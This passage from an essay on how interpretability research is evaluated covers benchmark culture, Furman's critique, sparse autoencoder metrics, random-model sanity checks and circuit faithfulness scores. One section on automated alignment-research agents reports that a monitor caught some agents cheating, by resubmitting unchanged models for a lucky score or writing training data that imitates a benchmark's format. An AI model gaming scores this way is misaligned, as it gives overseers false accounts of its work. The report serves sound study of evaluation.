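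Pluralists can point to the remainder account, which is true of networks that differ in their details, and to neurons that match both a representation and a coset. Neither team was wrong to describe the neurons as it did. But pluralism doesn't extend to the claims that caused the arguments. There is only one correct answer to whether the angles have been added before the signal reaches the neurons, and to whether the network multiplies matrices.

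For a pragmatist, the most interesting case is how Nanda and colleagues used their account to follow training. This worked, and it would have worked just as well if the network had not used the clock algorithm, because the measurements depend only on which frequencies the network uses. A successful application supports only the parts of an explanation that it relies on, so this one did not support the account of how the network combines two angles, which later came into doubt.

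The slow progress on these networks is a problem for the realist. The decisive observations were specific to each case, such as the distance between two inputs or the direction shared by 25 neurons, and researchers thought of them only after learning from a rival account where to look. Three years after the first paper, specialists still disagree about whether a one-layer network that adds two numbers uses the clock algorithm. The best account of the permutation networks covers about half of them.

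## How machine learning came to be run by benchmarks

When machine learning researchers disagree about which of two methods is better, they usually run both on the same test and compare the scores. That couldn't settle the argument about the clock and the pizza, because both networks had perfect accuracy and the dispute was about how they achieved it. Mechanistic interpretability developed within machine learning, and its researchers adopted many of the field's working habits.

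### One task, one hidden test, one number

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists four parts of a benchmark: a learning problem that says what to predict, a standard dataset split into a training set and an evaluation set, a metric, and a public leaderboard. In MNIST, a famous example, the problem is to name the digit in a small image of handwriting. There are 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for evaluation. The metric is accuracy,

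$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{f(x_i)=y_i\},$$

where $f$ is the model, $x_i$ is one of the $n$ evaluation images and $y_i$ is its correct label.

The statistician David Donoho, in *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), calls this arrangement the common task framework. In his version, a referee hides the evaluation data from the competitors and runs their submissions on it. The secrecy matters because a program can score 100% on examples it has already seen by storing them in a lookup table.

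A hidden test also tolerates a great many attempts. Suppose researchers submit $k$ models, all built without any knowledge of the evaluation set. By a standard result in statistics, there is at least a 95% chance that every one of the $k$ scores lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(40k)}{2n}}$$

of the accuracy the model would have on an endless supply of similar examples. With 10,000 evaluation images, this margin is 1.4 percentage points for one model, 2.3 for a thousand models and 3.0 for a million. Going from a thousand attempts to a million therefore costs less than one point of precision. The guarantee lapses once people look at the scores and adjust their next model accordingly, which in practice everyone does.

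### From speech recognition to ImageNet

Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, recall that formal evaluation was not part of AI research in the late 1970s, when Church was a graduate student. Speech recognition had an especially bad reputation. In 1969 John Pierce of Bell Labs published a letter comparing its researchers to mad inventors and untrustworthy engineers, and funding suffered. The US defence research agency DARPA funded some speech research until the mid-1970s, then stopped for about ten years.

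Charles Wayne, a programme manager, restarted the funding in the mid-1980s by putting evaluation at the centre. Church and Hestness think that no other kind of programme could have found money in America at the time. The linguist Mark Liberman, who later wrote a history of the period with Wayne, explains that a sponsor who is afraid of being fooled can safely pay for progress on a score that somebody else computes. From about 1986, DARPA had several teams work in parallel on the same recordings of people reading aloud, and scored every team in the same way. The vocabularies grew from 1,000 words to 64,000.

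Machine learning also acquired the habit by another route. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, researchers interested in learning split off from the rest of AI and held their first workshop in 1981. By the late 1980s they needed better tests. David Aha, a graduate student, put a collection of datasets online at the University of California, Irvine, for anyone to download, and researchers began to publish comparisons of algorithms on the same datasets.

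In 2012, a result in the ImageNet competition won most of the field over to deep learning. In this annual competition, held from 2010 to 2017, programs sorted photographs into a thousand categories. A deep neural network called AlexNet won in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) treats this win as the widely accepted start of the shift to deep learning. Many researchers had looked down on neural networks until then. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a collection of interviews, Andrew Gordon Wilson says that they only started to change their minds after a striking result on a benchmark everyone understood, and that without such a result the change might never have happened.

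### How a score makes up for weak theory

AlexNet won without needing a theory of why deep networks should work. Something similar happened three years later, when Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced a step that rescales the numbers passing between layers during training. With it, they matched a leading image classifier in a fourteenth of the training steps. They attributed the gain to keeping each layer's inputs stable while earlier layers change. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, made those inputs unstable again by adding noise after the rescaling, and the networks trained about as well as before.

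Ioffe and Szegedy's explanation was probably wrong, but researchers could keep using the method because benchmarks had tested only whether it worked. Trying an idea that scores badly takes a few days of its inventor's time and doesn't affect anyone else, so it's reasonable to try things on a hunch, run them once or twice and keep whatever works. In interpretability, however, the explanation is the result, so a mistake like theirs would make the result wrong.

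### What benchmark culture costs

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, object to treating benchmark scores as measures of general abilities, because they argue that no fixed set of examples can represent abilities that broad. For example, researchers cite results on ImageNet as progress in "vision", but ImageNet tests whether a program can assign photographs to categories that somebody picked.

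Even for a narrow ability, a benchmark can measure something very different from what its name suggests. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) audited a benchmark that pairs each request with two pictures, one that makes the request harmless and one that makes it dangerous. The model should warn the user only in the second case. The audit compared two ways to judge whether two small models had detected the danger. One scored each model on answers that the testers supplied, and the other let the model answer freely and asked judges whether it had refused or warned. The team had predicted that the two methods would agree on at least 75% of scenes, but they agreed on 60% for one model and 44% for the other.

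According to a human annotator's labels for the free answers, the first model gave a warning in 75% of the dangerous scenes and 67% of the safe ones, a difference that could easily be chance. It mostly seems to warn people regardless of the picture. With only 24 pairs, this is weak evidence about the model, but it is enough to show that the name "safety score" overstated what the score measured.

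A score can also depend on the software around a model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle environments in which the player has to work out the rules by acting. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article on a company blog, reports that OpenAI announced a score of 99.9% for its model, while ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, measured 63%. ARC Prize also reported 99% when the model was connected through new software from the provider. The model is very capable either way, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that it needed no more actions than people do on the levels it completed. But a reader who sees only one of the percentages can't tell how much of the score is due to the model rather than the software.

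Small differences between scores are often noise. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that ideas should matter more than leaderboards, cites evidence that the best method often changes with the test set, and that rerunning a method from different random starting weights can shift its score by more than the improvement a paper reports. Companies can exploit this noise. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta privately tested 27 variants of its models on a popular leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants are equally good and their ratings differ only by chance, the highest rating will be about two standard errors too high on average.

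Benchmarks also affect what people study. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch, Denton and colleagues tracked the datasets that papers used from 2015 to 2020. Work on most tasks had become concentrated on fewer datasets, and those from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses. Several established approaches, including support vector machines and Bayesian networks, faded quickly after about 2014. In 2024, the sociologists Bernard Koch and David Peterson attributed this partly to benchmarks that reward little besides accuracy, which deep networks reliably gain when people make them bigger, as summarised in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025). If a high-status paper requires a record score, Koch and Peterson write, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods".

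Another explanation for that history is that the older approaches faded because they were worse. Koch and Peterson can't rule this out, and it is surely the main reason in image recognition. Their argument is stronger for questions that never had a benchmark, such as why a network works, because a researcher who spent 2014 on one of those had no record score to show for it.

### Rankings that survive new data

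In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether years of tuning models against the same evaluation set had made the scores meaningless. They collected new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and ran existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models ranked in nearly the same order, and gains on the old images came with slightly larger gains on the new ones. The team concluded that the new photographs were a little harder and that years of reuse had done little damage.

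Yadav and Bottou (2019) found much the same for MNIST in *Cold Case*, after reconstructing 50,000 test digits that the benchmark's creators had left out of the public version. Adapting to test scores seems to do far less harm in practice than is mathematically possible.

This is a good defence of benchmarks as a way to choose between methods. It doesn't answer Raji and colleagues' objection, because a benchmark can rank methods consistently without measuring the ability it is named for. The evidence also comes from image classifiers built before 2020. A language model trained on much of the internet may have been trained on the test questions and their answers, and testing image classifiers on new photographs can't show whether that happened.

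### Furman's argument

In 2025 the researcher Zach Furman argued that interpretability had copied the habits of benchmark-driven research without having the benchmarks. His argument can be set out in steps:

1. Research on capabilities has public, quantitative benchmarks that tie effort to ground truth, here meaning a known right answer for each test item.
2. These benchmarks eliminate bad ideas however plausible they sounded, so researchers can move fast on weak statistics and still converge on something useful.
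3. Interpretability has no such score for whether a network's internals now make sense.
4. Interpretability researchers have nevertheless inherited the fast, statistically loose style of the rest of machine learning.
5. Errors that a benchmark would have caught therefore survive, and others waste time refuting them.

As evidence, Furman cites three methods that attracted great excitement and then stalled: saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a classifier; labelling individual neurons by the inputs that excite them; and sparse autoencoders. In each case, he says, later work showed that much of the apparent insight was noise, was easy to fake or held only in selected examples. He also cites a study in which standard neuroscience tools gave a misleading picture of a microprocessor. He admits that he is being a bit harsh and that sparse autoencoders may still prove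 useful. He advises researchers to design their own safeguards, perhaps borrowing from physics or neuroscience, and to ask before publishing how they could be fooling themselves.

Batch normalisation and the stability of the ImageNet rankings both support his second step. In the first step, he gives capabilities research too much credit, as the audit of the safety benchmark shows, though researchers can still use a score with a misleading name to rule out methods that don't work.

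The third step needs rewording, because interpretability has many metrics. One of them, interchange-intervention accuracy, reached 100% on untrained language models with random weights. The field mostly lacks a metric that reliably gives false explanations low scores. Compact proofs come closest, though they also gave a zero to the coset account, which was partly correct.

Furman offers the least support for the fourth step. Psychology has no leaderboards, yet many of its well-known findings failed when others repeated the experiments. The lack of a decisive test may be enough to let errors survive, whatever habits researchers inherited. If so, his advice would still hold, but copying the habits of an older science would not be enough to prevent errors.

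### The call for interpretability benchmarks

Another possible response is to build the missing benchmarks. Räuker, Ho, Casper and colleagues (2022) had already called for them in their survey *Toward Transparent AI*. They complained that papers often evaluate interpretability methods poorly, and argued that a method should describe a network's computation correctly, not just plausibly. They wanted methods judged by whether they produce new, valid and actionable insights, and proposed benchmarks to test whether a method can rediscover known flaws in a network.

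Suppose a team trains an image classifier to label any picture containing a small yellow sticker as a bus. The team gives the classifier and an interpretability tool to people who don't know about the sticker, and counts how often they find the flaw. This test has a right answer, a useless tool will usually score badly on it, and nobody has to decide what counts as understanding.

In a discussion of his argument, Furman responded to a similar proposal, to test methods on networks whose workings researchers already know. He thought this would be very valuable but hard to do well. He said that researchers who train a network in a realistic way don't know whether it learned the algorithm they expected, while if they force it to learn a particular algorithm, both the training and the algorithm may be unrealistic. In either case, he said, people can't just raise the score and trust the result,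 as they might with a capabilities benchmark.

Räuker and colleagues' version partly avoids this problem, because the team in the example needs to know only that the sticker changes the answer, not how. But the benchmark then scores the discovery of flaws. A tool could find the sticker every time without correctly explaining the computation, and it would get no credit for correctly explaining some other part of the classifier.

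### AI agents with a number to raise

By 2026 AI systems were doing research themselves, and the difference between work with a score and work without one was easy to see. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions and leaks of private information. They chose these failures because public benchmarks already measured them.

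Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, saw the score and tried again. For each benchmark $b$, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved,

$$\mathrm{closed}(b) = \frac{\mathrm{score}_b - \mathrm{baseline}_b}{1 - \mathrm{baseline}_b}.$$

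A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 had closed half of the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed over three to five benchmarks. A method that closed half of the gap on two benchmarks and did nothing on a third would have an ordinary average of 33% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving on only one benchmark. The evaluator also disqualified methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

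The scores rose for all ten failures. For each failure, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. Agents given only one benchmark to improve did not find methods that generalised.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising a method. Together they covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers had one attempt with no feedback, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that picking the highest of so many noisy scores overstates how well the agents did.

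They also started 30 runs from the researchers' ideas, and these did no better than runs in which the agents chose their own direction. This is to be expected when a score is available and attempts are quick, because a poor starting point wastes only a few half-hour experiments.

The familiar side effects also appeared. The agents converged on whatever approach dominated the literature, and 98% of the methods against flattery used one technique. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance, and in ten it wrote training data to imitate a benchmark's format. None of the 39 became a reported method. The main limit, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, is that an agent has nothing to improve when a failure has no benchmark.

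### Judging research that has no score

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested AI models on work of that kind by asking them which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. No experiment can settle this, so they used the agreement of experienced researchers instead. A model wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

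The labels needed a lot of filtering. Before discussion, a researcher's preference matched that of others 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion, counting only judgements that the researcher felt strongly confident about, they matched 68% of the time. The team then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points and limited how often any proposal could appear. For the remaining 92 pairs, they estimate that an expert would agree with the label 77% of the time.

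The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and the others ranged down to about 41%. With 92 pairs, guessing gives a score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so only Fable 5 did detectably better than chance, and barely. It reached 60% only at maximum reasoning effort, and scored 48% at low effort.

The models did poorly partly because the test showed them the question each proposal answered, and they gave too much weight to how well the proposal answered it. On the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions, Fable 5 reached 69%. A reader of *TASTE* also objected that the researchers had discussed the proposals with one another while the models had not, and that without discussion the researchers agreed no more often than chance. The team accepted that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals.

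*IdeaTaste* (2026) tested AI models' research judgement by comparing more than 90,000 proposals they wrote, based on the literature up to 2025, with what researchers published in 2026, rather than by asking anyone which proposals they preferred. The models found the directions a field was taking but rarely the concrete approaches. This measure has its own bias, because it counts a good idea that nobody published as a miss. However, expert reviewers who didn't know which proposals were AI-written also gave the lowest marks to those that resembled no human paper.

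Explaining a network is currently more like judging proposals than reducing flattery. If agents take over much of the work, they will probably make fast progress on whatever metric people give them, but in interpretability that metric could be a bad one. For example, an agent told to raise interchange-intervention accuracy, with no limit on the alignment map, would have an incentive to use the kind of map that fits a random network just as well.

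## What single-number measures of understanding miss

Interchange-intervention accuracy is a summary statistic, a single percentage computed from thousands of separate swaps. Very different situations can produce the same percentage, so an agent could raise it without explaining anything. Olah and Jermyn argue that interpretability is too young a field to depend on summary statistics.

### Four datasets with the same statistics

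Their opening example is a set of four small datasets that the statistician Francis Anscombe published in 1973. Each has eleven $(x, y)$ points. In all four datasets, $x$ averages 9.0 and $y$ averages 7.5, the standard deviations are 3.3 and 2.0, the correlation is 0.82, and the best-fitting line is $y = 3 + 0.5x$. The datasets look very different on a graph, but someone who had only these figures might think they were identical.

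| Dataset | What a graph shows | Value of $y$ at $x = 13$, where the line gives 9.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Points scattered around a rising line | 7.58 |
| 2 | A smooth curve that rises, flattens and begins to fall | 8.74 |
| 3 | Ten points almost exactly on a line, and one far above it | 12.74 |
| 4 | Ten points at $x = 8$ and one at $x = 19$ | no point there |

Someone who suspected a curve could calculate another statistic that would reveal it. But they would have to suspect a curve first, and most people would get the idea from the graph. The argument for looking before measuring can be set out in steps:

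1. In a mature field, researchers know which hypotheses are worth comparing, so they can choose a measurement that should come out differently under each. A gravitational-wave experiment can test general relativity against one named rival.
2. In a young field, they don't know what the candidates are. A physicist in the 1800s who listed explanations for the Sun's energy would have left out nuclear reactions.
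3. One number can help to choose between a few known hypotheses, but it carries too little information to suggest a new one.
4. In interpretability, researchers have seldom established that a metric tracks the property they named it after, so measuring it very precisely only looks rigorous.

Olah and Jermyn expect good metrics to grow out of close study of examples, and they want researchers to distrust new metrics at first. They say summary statistics are so popular because they can be shown in line plots, which every scientist can read, and because a paper in a familiar format is easy to defend. To show thousands of features, researchers have to build custom interactive software, much as early chemists had to make their own glassware.

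The dispute over modular addition fits the second and third steps well. One ratio distinguished the supposed clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm, but researchers calculated it only after someone had thought of the pizza algorithm.

### Structure too detailed to be an accident

Researchers who rely on looking need a way to tell real findings from imagined ones. Olah and Jermyn propose the *signal of structure*, a pattern so detailed that it can't have come from noise, the instrument or anything else except the object under study, even if nobody yet understands it. They compare finding such a pattern to an informal significance test in which the researcher rejects the hypothesis that it is noise without having predicted it.

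Their main example is Robert Hooke's drawings of cells, published in *Micrographia* in 1665. A flaw in a lens can blur or distort an image, but it can't produce rows of little compartments. The drawings would also be no weaker as evidence if Hooke had looked at hundreds of dull objects and left them out. Another example is the weights between curve detectors in an image classifier. Olah and colleagues found that an early detector connects to a later one of the same orientation through positive weights arranged along a curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. For detectors of other orientations, the whole pattern rotates.

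The comparison with Hooke also comes from that essay, *Zoom In*, which in 2020 found no shared way to judge interpretability work. It said that researchers from deep learning tended to want a benchmark for interpretability methods, while those from human-computer interaction preferred user studies, in which people might, for instance, try to predict a model's answers with and without an explanation. *Zoom In* suggested a third standard, that of natural science. It added that microscopes had been of little scientific use for about fifty years before Hooke's book, and that the discovery of cells was a qualitative result.

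Detailed structure is good evidence that something is there, but it may not show which explanation is right. *Zoom In* quotes three claims that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. The first two, that cells are the units of living things and that each is also a distinct entity, have lasted. The third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Similarly, two teams studying the permutation networks saw real patterns in the neurons, but neither had the full mechanism.

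Sometimes the structure comes from the input rather than the network. Olah and Jermyn give the example of a saliency map for a photograph of a bird, which may show a crisp outline that was already in the photograph. They warn that the same can happen whenever two things interact, such as a network and its input, and they grant that it is extremely easy to fool oneself with qualitative research. So the claim that a pattern can't be an artefact needs evidence. One way to get it is to repeat the procedure on a network with random weights and see whether the pattern survives.

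### What a sparse autoencoder optimises

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the interpretability tool with the most metrics, so they are a good test of the argument. An SAE takes the activations $x$ from one place in a network and rewrites them in two steps:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D.$$

Each entry of $h$ is the strength of one dictionary item, each column of $W_D$ is that item's direction, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. In the basic design, training reduces the loss

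$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1.$$

The first term is the *reconstruction error*, the squared distance between the activations and their reconstruction. The second adds up the strengths of all the items, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets how much this matters. Researchers usually report *sparsity* as $L_0$, the average number of items active at once. They often report reconstruction as *explained variance*,

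$$1 - \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. This is 0 for an SAE that always outputs the average and 1 for one that copies its input perfectly.

Each dictionary item is meant to match a feature the network uses, but no term in the loss depends on whether it does. Suppose a network has features along $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ that are active together with strengths 3 and 4, so the activations are $(3, 4)$. A dictionary with both features reconstructs this exactly, at a penalty of $7\lambda$. A dictionary with a single item along $(0.6, 0.8)$ also reconstructs it exactly, with a strength of 5 and a penalty of only $5\lambda$. If the two features often occur together in these proportions, training will favour the item that merges them. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, count such merging among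 the known problems with sparsity as a goal. They also describe the extreme case of an unlimited dictionary in which only one item is active at a time. It could reconstruct everything perfectly but would explain nothing, because it would be a lookup table.

Olah and Jermyn's example of a misleading metric comes from this work. Their team had tried a penalty based on the tanh function, which levels off at 1, so the penalty comes closer to counting the active items than to adding up their strengths. The summary statistics looked very promising, but the researchers later examined individual features and found that the statistics were misleading.

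Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and measured progress mainly by how accurately the SAEs reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. The team found designs that scored better, but later concluded that the first six months of work after SAEs became popular had taught it little about whether they could give a readable account of any activation. A perfect reconstruction would have been ideal, but nobody could say what a smaller error meant, or how small it had to be.

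The team learned more from tasks with a clear outcome. For example, it had predicted that a classifier built on a few SAE features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary one, but this was mostly false. SAEs were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as signs that a model represents whether it knows about a particular person or thing. The team cut back its SAE research as part of a wider change of strategy.

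### Good scores for partly random dictionaries

Measuring how far reconstruction can mislead requires data whose features are known. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations by adding up features they had chosen. They trained four SAE designs on these activations and counted how many of the features appeared in each dictionary. Three designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, a failure that only the fourth design avoided.

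No such count is possible for a real language model, so the team built SAEs that could not have learned much and checked whether the usual tests would detect this. In the "frozen decoder" version, every dictionary item kept a random direction throughout training. In the "frozen encoder" version, the pattern of inputs that activates each item was random. The "soft-frozen decoder" version let the directions move only slightly from their random starting points.

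The soft-frozen SAEs did almost as well as ordinary ones on three popular tests:

- **Interpretability.** A language model reads texts that activate a dictionary item and writes a short description. A second model uses the description to predict which of 100 new texts activate the item, when half of them do. The soft-frozen version scored 0.87 and the ordinary one 0.90.
- **Probing.** A simple classifier tries to detect a property of a text, such as its topic or sentiment, from a single item. The scores were 0.69 and 0.72, where guessing gives 0.50.
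- **Editing.** The researchers replace some of the values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should now place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The scores were 0.73 and 0.72.

The more restricted versions did less well, which the headline figures conceal. These are typical results for two common SAE designs:

| | Ordinary | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
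|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance (JumpReLU design) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Editing (BatchTopK design) | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

So the tests do detect some of what training adds. The soft-frozen version isn't fully random either, since a direction can tilt towards something real while staying near its starting point. The safest conclusion is that a score of 0.90 is much less impressive when a dictionary of nearly random directions gets 0.87. Korznikov and colleagues describe the result as a criticism of how the field evaluates SAEs, not a verdict against the method.

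One possible explanation for the probing scores is that some features match concepts by luck. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has tens of thousands of features, and the test uses the one that best matches each concept.

The experiment is also a problem for Olah and Jermyn, because inspecting the features would not have revealed the problem with these SAEs. The best items in the frozen dictionaries also seemed to stand for single, fairly abstract ideas. One responded to expressions about future events and deadlines, another to words for kindness and other good qualities. A researcher who saw only these examples could easily have taken them as a sign of structure. But language itself has a lot of structure, and the activations carry some of it whichever dictionary is used.

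Reconstruction can also stop improving long before an SAE's features settle. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on less data with a full SAE trained on activations from 500 million tokens. After 25 or 50 million tokens, reconstruction was very close to the full SAE's. But by a strict standard, only 2% of one SAE's features matched features of the full SAE after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. Someone who stopped training when reconstruction levelled off would have stopped while most of the features were still changing.

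The unmatched features may not be noise. Ghosh and colleagues cite work that found that features that change between training runs contribute little to reconstruction and lie in small groups of directions that do recur. Different runs may produce the same plane with different axes. If so, the plane is a fact about the network, but a person who needs named features still has to choose the axes.

### Random transformers

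In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model rather than the SAEs. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. In some versions they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of similar size, and in another they used the developers' copy from before training. As a control, they fed a trained model a new random vector for every token, even when a token was repeated.

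For 100 items from each SAE, a language model wrote a description and then judged whether the highlighted words in a text were ones that activate the item. In the largest model, the results for trained and random weights overlapped, while the control was near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower, and an earlier study of one-layer models had found a clear difference. The test therefore became less informative as the models grew, which is a problem because the field wants to understand large models.

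The descriptions of the random models' features may have been accurate. Most words are rare, so text is already sparse before any network processes it, and a random network can scramble a word without losing the information that identifies it. An SAE can then find a feature that responds to that one word. "The word *river*" accurately describes such a feature, even though the model didn't learn it.

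Heap and colleagues found a measure that does separate the two cases. If $p_t$ is the share of an item's total activation that falls on token $t$, the item's entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t.$$

An item that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers hold more abstract features. In random models, it stayed low. But the control, whose inputs were meaningless, had high entropy throughout. High entropy alone is therefore not a sign of quality, and a researcher who trained SAEs to maximise it could end up with items that don't respond to anything specific.

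Looking at examples would probably have helped here, unlike with the frozen dictionaries. A person who reads a list of features that each respond to one word will suspect that something is missing, even if the list has a high automatic score.

### Eight metrics and a steering test

*SAEBench* was an attempt to make up for the weakness of any one metric by using several. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored them with eight metrics, including versions of the interpretability, probing and editing tests. They also measured how well a language model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its real activations. This score, called loss recovered, is

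$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0},$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's usual prediction error, $H^*$ is its error with the reconstruction and $H_0$ is its error when zeros replace the activations. Suppose these are 2.0, 2.5 and 12.0. The score is then 95%, which sounds excellent, although the error has grown by a quarter. It is so high because setting a whole layer to zero wrecks the model, and almost anything is better than that. With a milder form of damage that raised the error only to 7.0, the same SAE would score 90%.

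The eight metrics often gave conflicting results. Matryoshka, a design that learns broad and narrow features together, was best on five of them but slightly worse than its rivals at reconstruction, so anyone choosing by reconstruction alone would have rejected it. Larger dictionaries improved reconstructions and descriptions but made most designs worse at isolating concepts. In particular, these designs became more prone to *absorption*, where an item for "starts with S" fires on most such words but misses an arbitrary few, which narrower items cover instead.

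Karvonen and colleagues keep the metrics separate because any weights would be arbitrary and a combined score would hide these trade-offs. They also warn that even the full set may miss what researchers learn by examining features by hand. The warning is fair, since Anscombe's datasets agreed on seven statistics but looked different when plotted.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested SAEs on the practical task of making a language model work a chosen concept into its answers. Another language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer with a zero for any of them scored zero. Asking the model to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning, and SAEs did worse than simple baselines.

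*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, May 2026) partly rebuts *AxBench*, which had relied on labels that language models wrote for the SAE's features. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features to the tags that people had put on their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept the 50 best matches per site and chose a strength for each feature. On several sites, the SAE then came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, though prompting still did better. Randomly chosen features with their original labels did about as badly as *AxBench* had reported.

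A low rating on this test may therefore mean that the feature is useless, that someone mislabelled it, that the strength was wrong or that the judge made a mistake. Jørgensen and Hansen found answers that plainly included the concept but still scored zero for it. Their own result is limited because they used labelled data to pick the best features, which shows only what an SAE can do when the researcher already knows what to look for. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) likewise reports that SAEs beat one standard steering method when researchers use only the most relevant feature and gradually reduce its strength from token to token.

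### The faithfulness of a circuit

For circuits, the usual number is a *faithfulness score*, the share of a model's performance that remains when a researcher keeps the circuit and ablates everything else. The standard example is the circuit for indirect object identification, such as working out that Kristi gave the mango to Juana. Wang, Variengien and colleagues identified this circuit in GPT-2 Small in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022).

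The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which are the separate units that make up the attention parts of its layers. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice. Others use this to steer later heads away from the repeated name, and those later heads copy the remaining name to the output. Wang and colleagues measured performance as

$$F = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{score of the right name} - \text{score of the repeated name}\big].$$

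The full model had an $F$ of 3.56 and the circuit fell short by 0.46, so the circuit's faithfulness was 87%.

This figure depends on what "ablate" means. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences in which all three names differ, such as one where Maria hands over the mango. They could also have used zeros, or averages over sentences from the task itself. An invented model shows how much this choice can matter. One part of the model identifies the right name. The model's preference for that name has a strength of 2 plus the outputs of two other parts. The first outputs 1 on any text, and the second outputs 1 if a name occurs twice and 0 if not. On sentences from the task, the preference is therefore $2 + 1 + 1 = 4$. Suppose a researcher claims that the part that identifies the right name is the whole circuit.

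| What replaces the other two parts | Preference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 2 + 0 + 0 = 2 | 50% |
| Averages over sentences with three different names | 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 | 75% |
| Averages over sentences from the task | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 | 100% |

Every row uses the same model and circuit, and none of the scores is a mistake. With zeros, the circuit has to produce the entire preference. With averages from the task, it only has to determine which of the two names to prefer, because the averages already indicate that some name is repeated.

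In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested how faithfulness scores depend on the way they are measured, using cases that included the indirect object circuit. They varied details such as whether to ablate whole components or only the connections between them, and what to replace the ablated parts with. Seemingly insignificant choices changed the scores a great deal. They concluded that a faithfulness score reflects the researcher's method as well as the circuit, and that the choice of ablation partly determines which task the circuit has to perform. A reported score of "87% faithful" is therefore incomplete without these details.

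Averaging over sentences can hide differences between a circuit and the full model, just as summary statistics hide the differences between Anscombe's datasets. Suppose the model's preference for the right name is 4 on every sentence, while the circuit's is 8 on half of the sentences and 0 on the rest. Both average 4, so the circuit's faithfulness, computed from these averages, is 100%, even though it doesn't match the model's preference on any sentence.

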